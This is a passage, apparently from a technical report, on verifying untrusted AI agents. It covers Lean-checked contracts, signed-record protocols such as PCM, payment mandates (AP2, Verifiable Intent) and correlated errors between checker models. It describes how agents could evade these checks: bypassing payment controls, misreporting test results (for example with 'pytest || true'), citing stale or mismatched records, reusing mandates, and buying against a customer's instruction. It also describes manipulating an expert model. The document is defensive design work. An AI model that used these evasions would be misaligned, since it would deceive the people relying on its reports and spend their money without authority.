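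Isolation fails if the agency's agent has another way to spend the family's money. Suppose it has obtained the family's card number and books a room for 1,500 euros without using the Airlock. The ledger still shows 900, so the clauses appear to hold, but the family has committed 2,400. Adding such payments to the tool models wouldn't help, because almost any call could then break the budget and the Airlock would have to refuse it. The paper instead proposes running the agent without network access and keeping payment credentials out of its reach. The agent may still need a connection to the company that hosts its language model. That company receives whatever the agent sends to the model, even if every tool call has a proof, so the parties must decide whether it may see that information.

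A tool model can be wrong about how an outside company behaves. If the payment company lets charges exceed their limits by 5 percent, charges can reach 2,100 euros when the ledger total is 2,000, even if every proof was valid. The Airlock can allow for this by recording a cap of 1,000 euros as 1,050, but only if someone knows about the tolerance. For conditions that the parties can't establish themselves, Ciliberto and colleagues propose recording who is responsible for each one, what evidence supports it and which risks the parties accept. Such an agreement helps settle who pays after a failure but doesn't prevent one.

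The contract's wording may not match what the family wanted. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates or destinations. Their own travel contract has a similar gap. Its formal goal requires a booked hotel for each night and a granted visa but doesn't restrict where the hotels are, so well-rated hotels in three different countries would satisfy it. It also doesn't require good value, so an agency that earns a commission on the price could spend nearly the whole 2,000 euros even when cheaper hotels were just as good.

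The paper proposes to remedy this with a "formalizer" agent, which would draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for unwanted trips that the clauses permit. The family could then add the missing requirement before signing. The paper also suggests reusing contract templates that people have already reviewed, but it doesn't test either remedy.

The expert can also give a wrong answer. A hotel owner could write a description that leads the language model to give a bad hotel an 8. The record would correctly show the rating, and every proof that relied on it would still be valid. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the expert on borderline and deceptive examples and specifying which evidence it receives. They also keep the first rating for a given hotel and set of evidence, so that the agent can't keep asking until it gets a 7. But a mistaken rating then lasts as long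 as a correct one, unless the contract specifies when new evidence permits another assessment.

Ciliberto and colleagues see an advantage in trusting these components instead of the agent, because the parties can examine them once and reuse the result for any agent. The advantage is substantial when people often replace the model behind an agent. But a hostile agent that can't prove a false statement can still look for a bad trip that the wording permits or a bad hotel that the expert likes. The family therefore needs to test the wording and the expert against someone who is trying to exploit them.

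### Preconditions and postconditions for each action

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes another way to use Lean with agents. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. For a refund, the precondition might be that the amount is no more than what is left to refund, and the postcondition that the total refunded has risen by exactly that amount. Lean checks the conditions for each step, and the steps then form a chain that covers the whole task. The paper also reports a test of how often an incomplete rule lets harmful actions through.

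The agent's language model only proposes actions, while a small program decides whether they run. The program also checks what each proof assumes, because Lean allows a placeholder for an unfinished part of a proof, and a proof could otherwise pass with a gap in it. Assumptions that logic can't settle, such as a language model's judgment that two sentences mean the same thing, must appear by name so that the user can reject them.

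Koomullil compared three arrangements by injecting unsafe actions in a controlled file system. The Lean checks blocked 67 percent of these actions, a list of forbidden text patterns blocked 28 percent, and a system without checks blocked none. The Lean checks also allowed every legitimate destructive action in the test. But they fell short of the 95 percent target Koomullil had set in advance because the rules were incomplete, and about a third of the unsafe actions satisfied every written condition.

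The log showed which conditions needed extending, so the errors were easy to locate. That was possible because Koomullil had injected the unsafe actions and knew which they were. In ordinary use, someone would first have to notice that an approved action had done harm. The test also covered only one small environment, so the 67 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for other systems.

An author who writes conditions for each action must foresee how that action could cause harm. For example, the author might let an agent delete anything inside one folder but overlook a link there to a file elsewhere. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* reduces this burden by having the author state what must remain true and the Airlock derive the condition for each call. If a clause protects all files outside the folder and the tool model includes the effects of links, the unsafe deletion has no valid proof. But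 the deletion can pass if the author forgets the clause or the tool model's developer forgets about links.

### Finding the proofs

The travel contract's obligations are mostly simple arithmetic, which Lean can often prove automatically. Other obligations may involve many possible outcomes and many facts the agent can't see. No general procedure can decide every statement in Lean's logic. The Airlock doesn't need one because it only checks proofs. But if the agent doesn't find a proof in time, it can't make the call even if the call is safe, which is a false rejection.

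Language models have made the search easier but not reliable. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) used them to look for proofs that systems such as robots and vehicles remain stable or stay away from unsafe states. The model proposes a formula, for example one describing a boundary that the system can't cross. Automatic solvers or Lean then check whether the formula meets the required conditions. This method found verified proofs for 81 of 105 problems (77 percent), compared with 60 percent when the model made a single proposal without feedback.

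In one problem, the solvers proved three of the four required statements but ran out of time on the fourth. The language model then proved it in Lean on the third attempt, after using Lean's error messages to correct a wrong name and a mismatched argument. The model could change only the proof, because the system kept the statement fixed. Cao and colleagues deliberately included difficult problems, so their success rate may be a poor guide to the rate for hotel bookings. Their results show that an untrusted model can do useful work when something else checks every result, but also that the search for a proof still often fails.

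The evidence that these methods work in practice is uneven. Necula and Lee ran their packet filters and timed them, and Koomullil measured how many unsafe actions the Lean checks stopped. Ciliberto and colleagues have published code and machine-checked versions of their theorems, which is strong evidence that the guarantees follow from the assumptions. But their travel session is only an illustration with schematic proofs, and the paper covers one agent under one contract.

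They leave it to later tests to determine whether people can write contracts that capture what they want, whether agents can find the proofs in time, and what resources the arrangement requires. They add that these tests must count completed tasks as well as violations and refusals.

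## Requiring records that the producer could not have written

Some refunds depend on a fact that neither a formal proof nor a simulation can establish, such as a manager's approval. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for any refund above 100 dollars. Suppose also that order 81 has no earlier refund this time, so a refund of 120 dollars stays within the 150 the customer paid. B's simulation will give the same result whether or not a manager approved the refund.

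Agents often support their proposals with claims of this kind. A coding agent may ask another agent to publish a change because the tests passed, or a research agent may pass on a figure because it came from an official website. B could repeat some of these events, such as the test run, but not a manager's decision.

B needs an attested record that A could neither write nor change. A's signature doesn't help, since A can sign a false claim as easily as a true one.

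### A signer and a log outside the agent's control

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), takes its name from proof-carrying code but uses signed records in place of mathematical proofs. The agent never holds a signing key. A separate service, the signer, holds the keys and keeps a log. The process has five steps:

1. Before A uses a tool, it asks the signer, which applies a policy. The signer may allow the call, flag it, refuse it or ask a person, and it records the decision.
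2. If the policy calls for a person's answer, the signer puts the question to someone its configuration names, and records both the question and the answer.
3. The tool runs. For calls that matter, a separate program called an executor runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. For other calls, A runs the tool and reports the result itself.
4. To send B a message, A writes the request and its claims and attaches the log records that support each claim. The signer adds the time and a unique number, then signs the message as coming from A's current session. It refuses to sign as anyone else.
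5. B checks the message and the records against the signer's public key, without having to contact A or the signer.

The log is a Merkle tree, and the signer signs its length and root from time to time. A can then use about 20 hashes to prove that a log of a million records contains a particular record, unaltered. To protect private details, the log holds a keyed fingerprint of each call's inputs instead of the inputs themselves, and A reveals only the inputs that a claim needs.

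A Merkle tree alone doesn't stop a dishonest signer from keeping two logs with different histories. B can therefore require signatures from witnesses, outside parties that sign a new root only if it is consistent with every root they have seen before.

### Self-reports, attested results and three verdicts

Suppose A says that the refund software passed its tests. If A ran the tests, the log shows only that A reported a pass. If an executor ran them, the result comes from a program that A doesn't control. The signer labels each result according to who logged in to report it, so A can't change the label by writing "attested" in its own report.

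B gives each claim one of three verdicts:

- **Proven:** the evidence is authentic, and an attested record in it matches the claim.
- **Unproven:** A sent no evidence, or only its own report, or a record that shows less than the claim. For example, a record of an attempt to connect to a website doesn't show that the connection succeeded.
- **Failed:** the claim is malformed, the evidence doesn't pass the checks, or no record in it supports the claim.

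B rejects the whole message if any claim fails. If no claim fails but at least one is unproven, B gets the result "accept-unproven" and should treat the unproven claim as resting only on A's word. For the refund, B could then hold the money and ask the manager directly, instead of having to pay or refuse at once.

### Matching the record to the claim

A genuine record can support a false claim if the rule for matching records to claims is too loose. Agents in PCM name their own tool calls. An agent could name a harmless file-read request "refund-81-approved", get a manager called Alice to approve it, and then cite her approval when asking for the refund. An early draft of the protocol allowed this. The published version requires three linked records: Alice's answer, the question the signer put to her, and the decision that identifies the tool call.

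The approval may also be for a different refund. In an early test, a receiver accepted a request for 50 dollars based on an approval for 5, because the protocol left the comparison to the receiver's own software. Ghosh then added an option that makes the verifier compare the approved terms with the request.

The command `pytest || true` runs tests and reports success even if they fail. An honest executor would record that success, so the protocol rejects any claim based on such a command. But a plain test command can also succeed without running the tests that matter, for instance because A wrote the settings file that selects them. B therefore has to decide in advance which test commands it will accept.

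Version 0.1 of the protocol has only four types of claim: a person approved a call, a test command passed, the agent reached a website, or the agent wrote a file. It has no claim for "the customer returned the parcel", so someone would have to define one, and the warehouse would have to record the parcel's arrival. B can request attested records only for events that someone other than A observed.

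### Approvals that narrow as agents pass them on

Alice may not want to approve each refund. In PCM, she can instead approve a grant, which lets a named agent make a certain kind of request under stated conditions until a stated time. In Ghosh's example, A may request refunds of up to 200 dollars on order 81 for one hour. The signer issues the first grant in a chain only after a person has approved its exact terms. That person can't be the agent receiving the grant, and the grant can last at most 24 hours.

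If the grant allows it, A can pass some of this authority to a helper agent. The helper's grant must expire no later than A's, and its conditions must be at least as strict. Let *C*<sub>0</sub> be the conditions Alice approved, *C*<sub>1</sub> those in the next grant, and so on to *C*<sub>*n*</sub>, and let Sat(*C*) be the set of requests that satisfy *C*. Then

Sat(*C*<sub>*n*</sub>) ⊆ … ⊆ Sat(*C*<sub>1</sub>) ⊆ Sat(*C*<sub>0</sub>)

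so no agent in the chain can make a request that Alice's conditions exclude.

The signer and B both enforce this by checking that, for each condition in the earlier grant, the later grant contains a condition on the same field that implies it. If the earlier grant has a limit of 200 dollars, A may pass on a limit of 100, because any amount within 100 is also within 200. If A leaves out the order number, the helper could ask for a refund on any order, so the signer refuses. The check also rejects some safe grants. For example, "at least 81 and at most 81" allows only order 81, but the check doesn't treat it as implying "equal to 81". Ghosh accepts this because a simple check makes it easier for separately written verifiers to agree.

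A shop should plan for two limitations of grants. Nobody can revoke a grant, so if Alice changes her mind after ten minutes, A can still use it for another fifty. The conditions also apply to each request separately, so A could ask for 120 dollars twice and satisfy a limit of 200 both times. B can reject a repeated message because it remembers past ones, but that doesn't stop A from sending a new message with the same amount. B's ledger catches the second refund, because the total would be 240 dollars and the customer paid only 150. B therefore still needs its own simulation.

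### What B still has to trust

B no longer depends on A's honesty for a proven claim, but it does depend on the signer, the executors and Alice. An executor could record a web request under the name of a command-line tool, so a successful request could pass as a successful test. The same key signs messages, grants and log roots, so anyone who steals it can forge all three. Witnesses can expose a forged log, but they don't sign messages or grants.

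It also matters who runs the signer. Ghosh recommends running it under a different user account, on a different machine, or in a separate trust domain. Any of these can protect the records from a language model that an attacker has taken over, but not from a hostile operator who runs the signer. A shop that operates both agents can run the signer itself. If A belongs to another company, the shop should insist on a signer that A's operator can't control.

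### The benchmark of false messages

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages built from real test runs, web requests, file changes and approvals. Of these, 712 were false. They fell into 16 classes, including invented events, failures reported as successes, altered records, records from another agent's session, repeated messages and widened grants. Ghosh labelled each message according to what had actually happened, without using the verifiers' answers.

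PCM accepted 10 of the 712 false messages, or 1.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 2.6 percent). All 10 cited genuine but outdated evidence. In five, the tests had passed, but someone then changed the code and the tests failed. In the other five, the sender cited an earlier version of a file that it had since overwritten.

The verifier rejected 626 of the other false messages and marked 76 as accept-unproven. The low error rate therefore depends on B not acting on unproven claims. If it did, it would accept 86 false messages, or 12 percent. Of 83 honest messages, the verifier accepted 69, marked 12 as unproven and rejected 2. In the 12 unproven messages, the agent cited real approvals but didn't ask the verifier to confirm that they covered the request. In the 2 rejected messages, the agent had reached a website, but the site responded that the page didn't exist, and the log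 recorded this as a failed call.

Checking a message took about a millisecond. A message with one claim was typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without evidence.

Ghosh built the protocol and the benchmark, and chose the classes of lie. The results also come from a second run. In the first, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages, including 6 that used an approval given for something else and 7 that exploited an internet address that different programs read differently. Ghosh fixed these faults, added messages to test the fixes and ran the benchmark again. This was a sensible way to improve the protocol, but the final rate partly measures performance on problems Ghosh had already found. Even after the fixes, the protocol missed two of the four targets Ghosh had set before the first run. It still accepted some false messages when the target was none,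 and it proved 97.4 percent of honest claims when the target was at least 99 percent.

The confidence interval doesn't account for lies that Ghosh didn't think of, and the error rate depends on the mix of message classes. All 10 errors came from a class of 40 messages, so PCM accepted a quarter of that class. A hostile agent that knew this would send only the kind of lie that succeeds.

### What the rival protocols were built to check

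Ghosh compared PCM with plain A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, and with models of six deployed protocols. Two of the six deal with purchases by agents: the Agent Payments Protocol, defined in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, and Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft standard for proving what a customer authorized.

| Protocol | What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, of 712 |
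|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | Nothing in the message | 712 |
| A2A with a signed agent card | The signature on the sender's description of itself | 712 |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the intended recipient | 702 |
| RFC 9421 with a replay check | The sender's signature and whether the message is a repeat | 682 |
| SCITT | Whether the cited records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Who authorized a purchase, and within what limits | 509 |
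| AP2 | Who authorized a purchase, and within what limits | 504 |
| PCM | Whether another party's record supports each claim | 10 |

Plain A2A accepted everything because its design includes no check on what a message claims. Ghosh built the six models from the protocols' specifications instead of running their software, and added them after seeing PCM's results.

Some of the rivals also serve a different purpose. Of the 712 false messages, 450 concerned tests, websites or files, which a payment protocol has no reason to record. The AP2 model accepted all 450. It rejected 208 of the other 262, though Ghosh notes that it rejected 63 of these only because they lacked information the model needed. Ghosh's best estimate is that AP2 would accept 553 of the 712 messages in a faithful test. The table therefore shows that a receiver can't use AP2 to verify general claims, but it gives little evidence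 about how well AP2 protects purchases.

Receipts from SCITT, a standard for public logs of signed statements, caught many forged records. But SCITT has no rule for deciding whether a record supports a claim, so a sender could cite a true record in support of a false statement. Even when messages had to pass the checks of SCITT, AP2 and RFC 9421 together, 365 false messages (51 percent) got through.

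### One unverifiable agent in a chain

In PCM, a claim must rest on records from the sender's own session. If agent C ran the tests, agent A can't prove this to agent B by attaching C's records, so C must make the claim to B itself. Without such a rule, one false claim can become the basis for every later agent's work.

Zhou examines how far verification can reach along a chain that a person starts and in which each agent works on the previous agent's output. A verifier can replay an agent's computation to check whether the agent ran the model it declared. Under Zhou's Chain Verifiability Theorem, if nobody can verify one agent's computation, nobody can trace any later agent's output through verified computation back to the person who started the chain, even if every later agent is perfectly repeatable.

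Since nobody can verify *v*<sub>*k*</sub>, it may have run any model and produced any output. The next agent takes that output as its input. Replaying the next agent shows that it processed the input faithfully, but not that the input was right. The same is true of each agent after it.

Suppose an intake agent reads a customer's email, a second agent applies the refund policy, and A sends the request to B. The customer asked to exchange a pair of shoes, but the intake agent wrote "wants a refund of 120 dollars". If nobody can replay the intake agent's model, B has no assurance that the customer wanted a refund, even if it verifies the other two agents perfectly.

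Zhou recommends putting models with repeatable output in the middle of a chain and less repeatable ones at the end, where no other agent depends on them. This order makes the chain easier to verify but doesn't make the models more accurate. If an unverifiable agent must go in the middle, Zhou recommends adding a checkpoint after it, where a person reviews the output, special hardware attests to which program ran, or a second run confirms the result.

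The theorem applies only to information that passes through the chain. If the customer confirms the refund with a signature on a phone, B can check that record directly and doesn't have to rely on the intake agent's reading of the email for that fact. A designer may therefore need only independent records of the few facts on which the decision depends, without making every agent verifiable.

Zhou also limits what agents can pass down a chain. Each agent has a certificate that lists its model, tools and permissions. When an agent creates a helper, the helper's certificate can't allow a higher level of access, additional models or more frequent requests than the agent's own. The helper must also be allowed at least one fewer level of further delegation. The certificate also contains a hash of the tool list, and an agent that acquires a new tool loses its access until someone approves the change.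 For tools with secret source code, the hash covers only the public description, so the supplier could change the tool without changing the hash.

### What AP2 and Verifiable Intent record

A shop that sells to an agent must find out what the customer authorized without relying on the agent's word. Existing payment systems assume a person is present at checkout, according to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards.

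AP2 treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker. It relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what the agent may buy and how it may pay. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a tennis racket and some balls from a particular shop for less than 300 dollars, and then goes out. The purchase proceeds as follows:

1. The agent turns the request into limits. A trusted surface, such as a screen that doesn't use a language model, shows them to the customer and gets a signature on two open mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.
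2. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs its exact contents and price.
3. The agent signs two closed mandates for that basket. Each contains a digest of the shop's signed offer.
4. Before releasing payment details, the company that supplies them checks the payment mandate against the customer's limits. The card network may do the same.
5. Before completing the sale, the shop checks that the purchase mandate matches the basket it signed and that the basket is within the customer's limits.
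6. Before processing the payment, the shop's payment processor checks that the payment details are valid for this basket.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which also record any refusal.

If the customer is present, they approve the exact basket and payment, and no open mandate is needed. Whether or not the customer is present, deterministic code must run the checks, even if a company uses an agent to handle its messages.

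The purchase mandate also protects the shop. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 works with, requires the mandate to include the shop's signature on the terms. The agent's platform then signs the whole document, so neither side can later change the terms unnoticed.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent builds a similar chain from up to three layers of signatures. In the first, a company such as the card issuer vouches for the key on the customer's device, usually for about a year. In the second, the device signs limits on the agent that last between 24 hours and 30 days. In the third, the agent chooses a purchase and signs it in two parts, each valid for about five minutes. The payment network gets the part with the payment details, the shop gets the part with the basket, and a shared digest links the two. If the customer has already approved the exact purchase, the agent only forwards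 that approval and no third layer is needed.

The customer's signature is the record that the agent could not have written, provided the agent can't use the customer's key. The agent's signature shows which basket it chose, and the shop and the payment companies have to check that choice against the customer's limits.

### What the mandates leave unproved

A valid mandate doesn't show that its limits match what the customer wanted. The agent writes the limits, and AP2 doesn't specify how. The customer can correct them on the trusted screen but may approve them without reading closely. The limits also can't capture everything the customer wants. Mastercard's system enforces limits on the amount, the shop and the payee, but treats a product's brand, colour and size as information only. An agent could buy a child's racket for an adult without breaking an enforceable limit. The Paypers reports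 that shops should get enough information about such purchases to decide whether to ask the customer for further confirmation.

The mandate may not come from the customer, because AP2 lets a verifier rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the customer's own credential. If the agent's provider signs the mandate, the producer's operator has written the record. Such a mandate can still protect a shop from an agent that an attacker has misled, but not from a dishonest provider or an intruder in the provider's systems.

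A hostile agent could also try to use one open mandate twice. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, but this rule depends on the agent's compliance, and AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. Two shops that each see a valid mandate for 300 dollars can't tell from their own records that the agent is spending 600. A company that sees both payments could detect the reuse if it keeps track of the mandates it has already accepted.

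AP2 doesn't yet cover agents that pass a mandate on to other agents, and its receipts don't show what happens after the sale. For the refund on order 81, the receipts could help show what the customer agreed to buy and that the shop accepted the order, but not whether the parcel arrived or came back.

Agents can also buy without a mandate. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway through the customer's existing account. The agent's provider has a record of the instruction, the shop has a record of the order, and the payment company has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the purchase to the instruction not to buy.

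If the shop required an AP2 mandate, the agent would have none to present. But many shops will probably keep their ordinary checkout for people, and an agent with access to the customer's account can use that checkout. The mandate protects the customer only if the agent has no other way to pay, just as Anderson's reference monitor works only if programs can't bypass it.

Luitel suggests turning each request into explicit limits that the customer approves before the agent starts, and attaching a temporary reference number to everything the agent does for that task. The shop would check the limits at checkout, and all the companies would keep that number in records that nobody could alter unnoticed. AP2 provides part of this, but it doesn't specify how long companies must keep their records, how anyone would retrieve them in a dispute, or who bears the loss.

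Lawmakers and standards bodies have begun to address the problem. A bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents acting for users to record their actions as they happen. According to Luitel, it wouldn't expressly require records that link the customer's instruction to the shop's order and the final charge. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is working on how agents can prove their authority, but its draft plan from February 2026 starts with agents inside a single organisation and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

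## Making the second checker independent

Even if B reruns the simulation and demands signed records, it can still pay a bad refund, for example because its simulator leaves out store credit. One remedy is to add a second checker and pay only if both approve. This turns away a few more good refunds, since either checker can refuse one by mistake. It also stops more bad refunds, but fewer if the second checker tends to miss the same ones as the first.

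A **common-mode failure** occurs when two checks fail on the same case because they share a cause. This happened to Bybit's signers, who all relied on the same altered interface.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose each of two checks misses 10 percent of bad refunds. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. Otherwise the answer also depends on the correlation between the misses, ρ, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 if the two checks always miss the same refunds. With miss rates *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>,

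P(both miss) = *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + ρ √[*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>) *m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>)]

With both rates at 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. Out of 1,000 bad refunds, the first check lets 100 through. The second check cuts that to 55, whereas an independent one would cut it to 10. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the rate at which both checks miss a bad refund, from 1 percent to 1.9 percent.

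A less accurate second checker can therefore be the better choice. If the first checker misses 10 percent of bad refunds and the second independently misses 20 percent, 2 percent get past both. If the second misses only 5 percent, but its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first checker's, about 3.8 percent get past both.

Two checkers can make correlated errors without communicating, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose a fifth of bad refunds involve store credit, and each check misses half of those and none of the others. Each check then misses 10 percent of bad refunds overall. Even if each check misses store-credit refunds at random, a quarter of them get past both, which is 5 percent of all bad refunds.

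The same reasoning applies to a producer and its checker. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a model that goes back to work by Eckhardt and Lee on software faults. For each task *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the producer makes a certain kind of mistake and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that a mistake gets through is

E[*b*] E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

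The covariance is positive when tasks that are hard for the producer also tend to be hard for the checker. Ghanem proposes estimating the effect by comparing the checker's miss rate on the producer's mistakes with its miss rate on mistakes that someone else planted. If B's checker misses 30 percent of A's mistakes but 10 percent of the planted ones, three times as many of A's mistakes get through as independence would predict. The result applies only to that pair, since the same checker might do much better with a different producer.

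### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers once hoped that people working separately would make independent errors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voting step takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability assumes that the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

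Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They could consult reference books but not one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

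Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, including six that never failed. Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same test if they failed independently. Their statistics imply about 126 such tests in a million, but they observed 1,255. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and a preliminary analysis found programs from both universities in every such group. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong result after rounding. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers remembered only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame either error on the specification,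 which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent correlated failures.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. They also describe more cautious uses of a second version. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. A Swedish railway turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. B could similarly hold the refund whenever two checks disagree, so that an error gets through only if both checks make it.

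In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the same specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle enclosing three points but computed the circle through all three, which can be larger. Programs in different languages often failed on exactly the same tests.

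Voting still helped, since single programs failed 387 times on average and groups of three that took the majority answer failed 131 times. But one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the single-program failures. The other 47 averaged about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that one program. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their three members failed on each of those tests.

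A designer who multiplies two checks' small error rates to claim that together they fail once in a billion cases is assuming that the checks fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can establish independence at that level.

### Four ways to separate a checker from the producer

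IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying critical systems, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, adapt these to agents, with incentives in place of finance. Their version of technical independence covers both what the checker has seen and which model it uses. The two are worth separating because changing one can help when changing the other doesn't.

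- **Information.** The checker gets its facts and its reading of the task from somewhere other than the producer.
- **Model.** The checker uses a different language model, or a method that isn't a language model at all.
- **Management.** The producer can't choose, configure or stop the checker.
- **Incentive.** Whoever runs the checker gains nothing from a pass.

A checker can be independent in one way but not in others. For example, a rival company's model that reads A's summary of the case is a different model from A but still relies on A for its information.

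### Errors that language models share

If A runs on one company's language model, B might choose another company's model and hope that it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random errors. In another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

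When two models are both wrong, B is better off if their answers differ, because B can then tell that at least one is wrong. If the models only answer "allow" or "refuse", there is only one wrong answer, so two mistaken models always agree. B can expose some shared failures by asking each model for something more specific, such as how much of order 81 is still refundable.

Using a checker from a different provider helps less than one might hope. After allowing for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on errors more often than two from different companies, by 2.2 percentage points in the first set and 6.6 in the second. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more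 similar as the models become more capable.

Newer measurements also suggest that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but voting couldn't identify which one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer to hard science questions, each with high confidence. That comparison covered only 46 questions, and the excess of shared errors over chance wasn't statistically significant.

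Shared errors also distort grading when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each of several providers as a judge and treated its answers as correct. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, especially those from the judge's own provider, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike* likewise found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

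A model may also favour its own writing. Ghanem cites work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models can recognise text they wrote and score it higher than human readers do. If A's model wrote the explanation for a refund, the same model may accept it too readily. B can reduce this risk by giving the checker the refund and the records without A's explanation.

### A fresh context or a different provider

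Sion and April compared the effect of changing the checker's information with the effect of changing its model. They registered their two main hypotheses before the experiment. They used three small web services, each with a written specification of ten requirements. They wrote the service for documents and payments themselves, and had other companies' models write the other two, for booking rooms and lending equipment.

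The services contained 46 seeded faults. Each was a small change to a correct program that visible tests didn't detect but hidden tests did. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests, wrote a program and its own tests, and could revise both for up to five rounds.

A verifier with no access to the builder's conversation then wrote more tests. It wrote the first of these from the specification alone, and the researchers froze them before showing it the builder's program. It could then add tests based on the code. The researchers also gave it slightly altered copies of the program that its tests had failed to reject, so that it could add tests to catch them. The verifier was another instance of Claude Sonnet 5.5 in one arrangement and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in another. Sion and April ran each service five times.

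| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults found | Wrong tests | Correct programs blocked, of 15 | Blocked after repairing the test software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% | 13 | 6 |
| Same model, fresh context, specification and program together | 93.7% | 1.0% | 11 | 6 |
| Same model, fresh context, both stages | 95.4% | 0.7% | 14 | 8 |
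| Another provider's model, both stages | 85.1% | 2.3% | 4 | 0 |

The percentages of faults found are averages over the three services. A test is wrong if it rejects the correct reference program, usually because it requires something the specification leaves open.

Sion and April used a sign test, which considers only which arrangement found each fault more often. If two arrangements were equally good, each fault on which they differed would be equally likely to favor either one. The fresh verifier of the same model did better than the builder's tests on 11 faults and worse on 1, with 34 ties. A result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 6 times in 1,000. The same verifier did better than the other provider's verifier on 13 faults and worse on none, with 33 ties. After correction for the two comparisons, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 5 times in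 10,000.

A fresh context helped on two of the three services. On the third, for equipment loans, the builder's tests and the same-model verifiers all found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. On the other two, the builder often wrote code that handled a subtle case correctly but didn't test it. For example, a customer's retried payment must not go through twice, even if the customer has logged in again in the meantime. The builder's code followed this rule, but its tests didn't check it, so they would have missed a later change that broke it. Over five runs, the builder's tests never caught this fault or a similar one, while the fresh verifier caught them in 6 of 10 attempts.

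Starting with the specification also exposed ambiguities. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one service, such as whether an empty payment label was valid. The same-model verifier repeatedly raised two of them when it began with the specification. The builder, the other provider's verifier and the verifier that saw the program from the start raised none. In the shop, a checker that reads the refund policy before it sees A's request might ask whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery. If it sees A's calculation first, it may adopt A's answer.

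The software that ran the tests called every test without arguments, so tests designed to run on several inputs failed on every program, including the correct one. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. They had excluded invalid tests when counting detected faults, but a check that blocks a program after any failed test would have counted their failures. The builder exposed the defect by replying that the tests themselves were broken.

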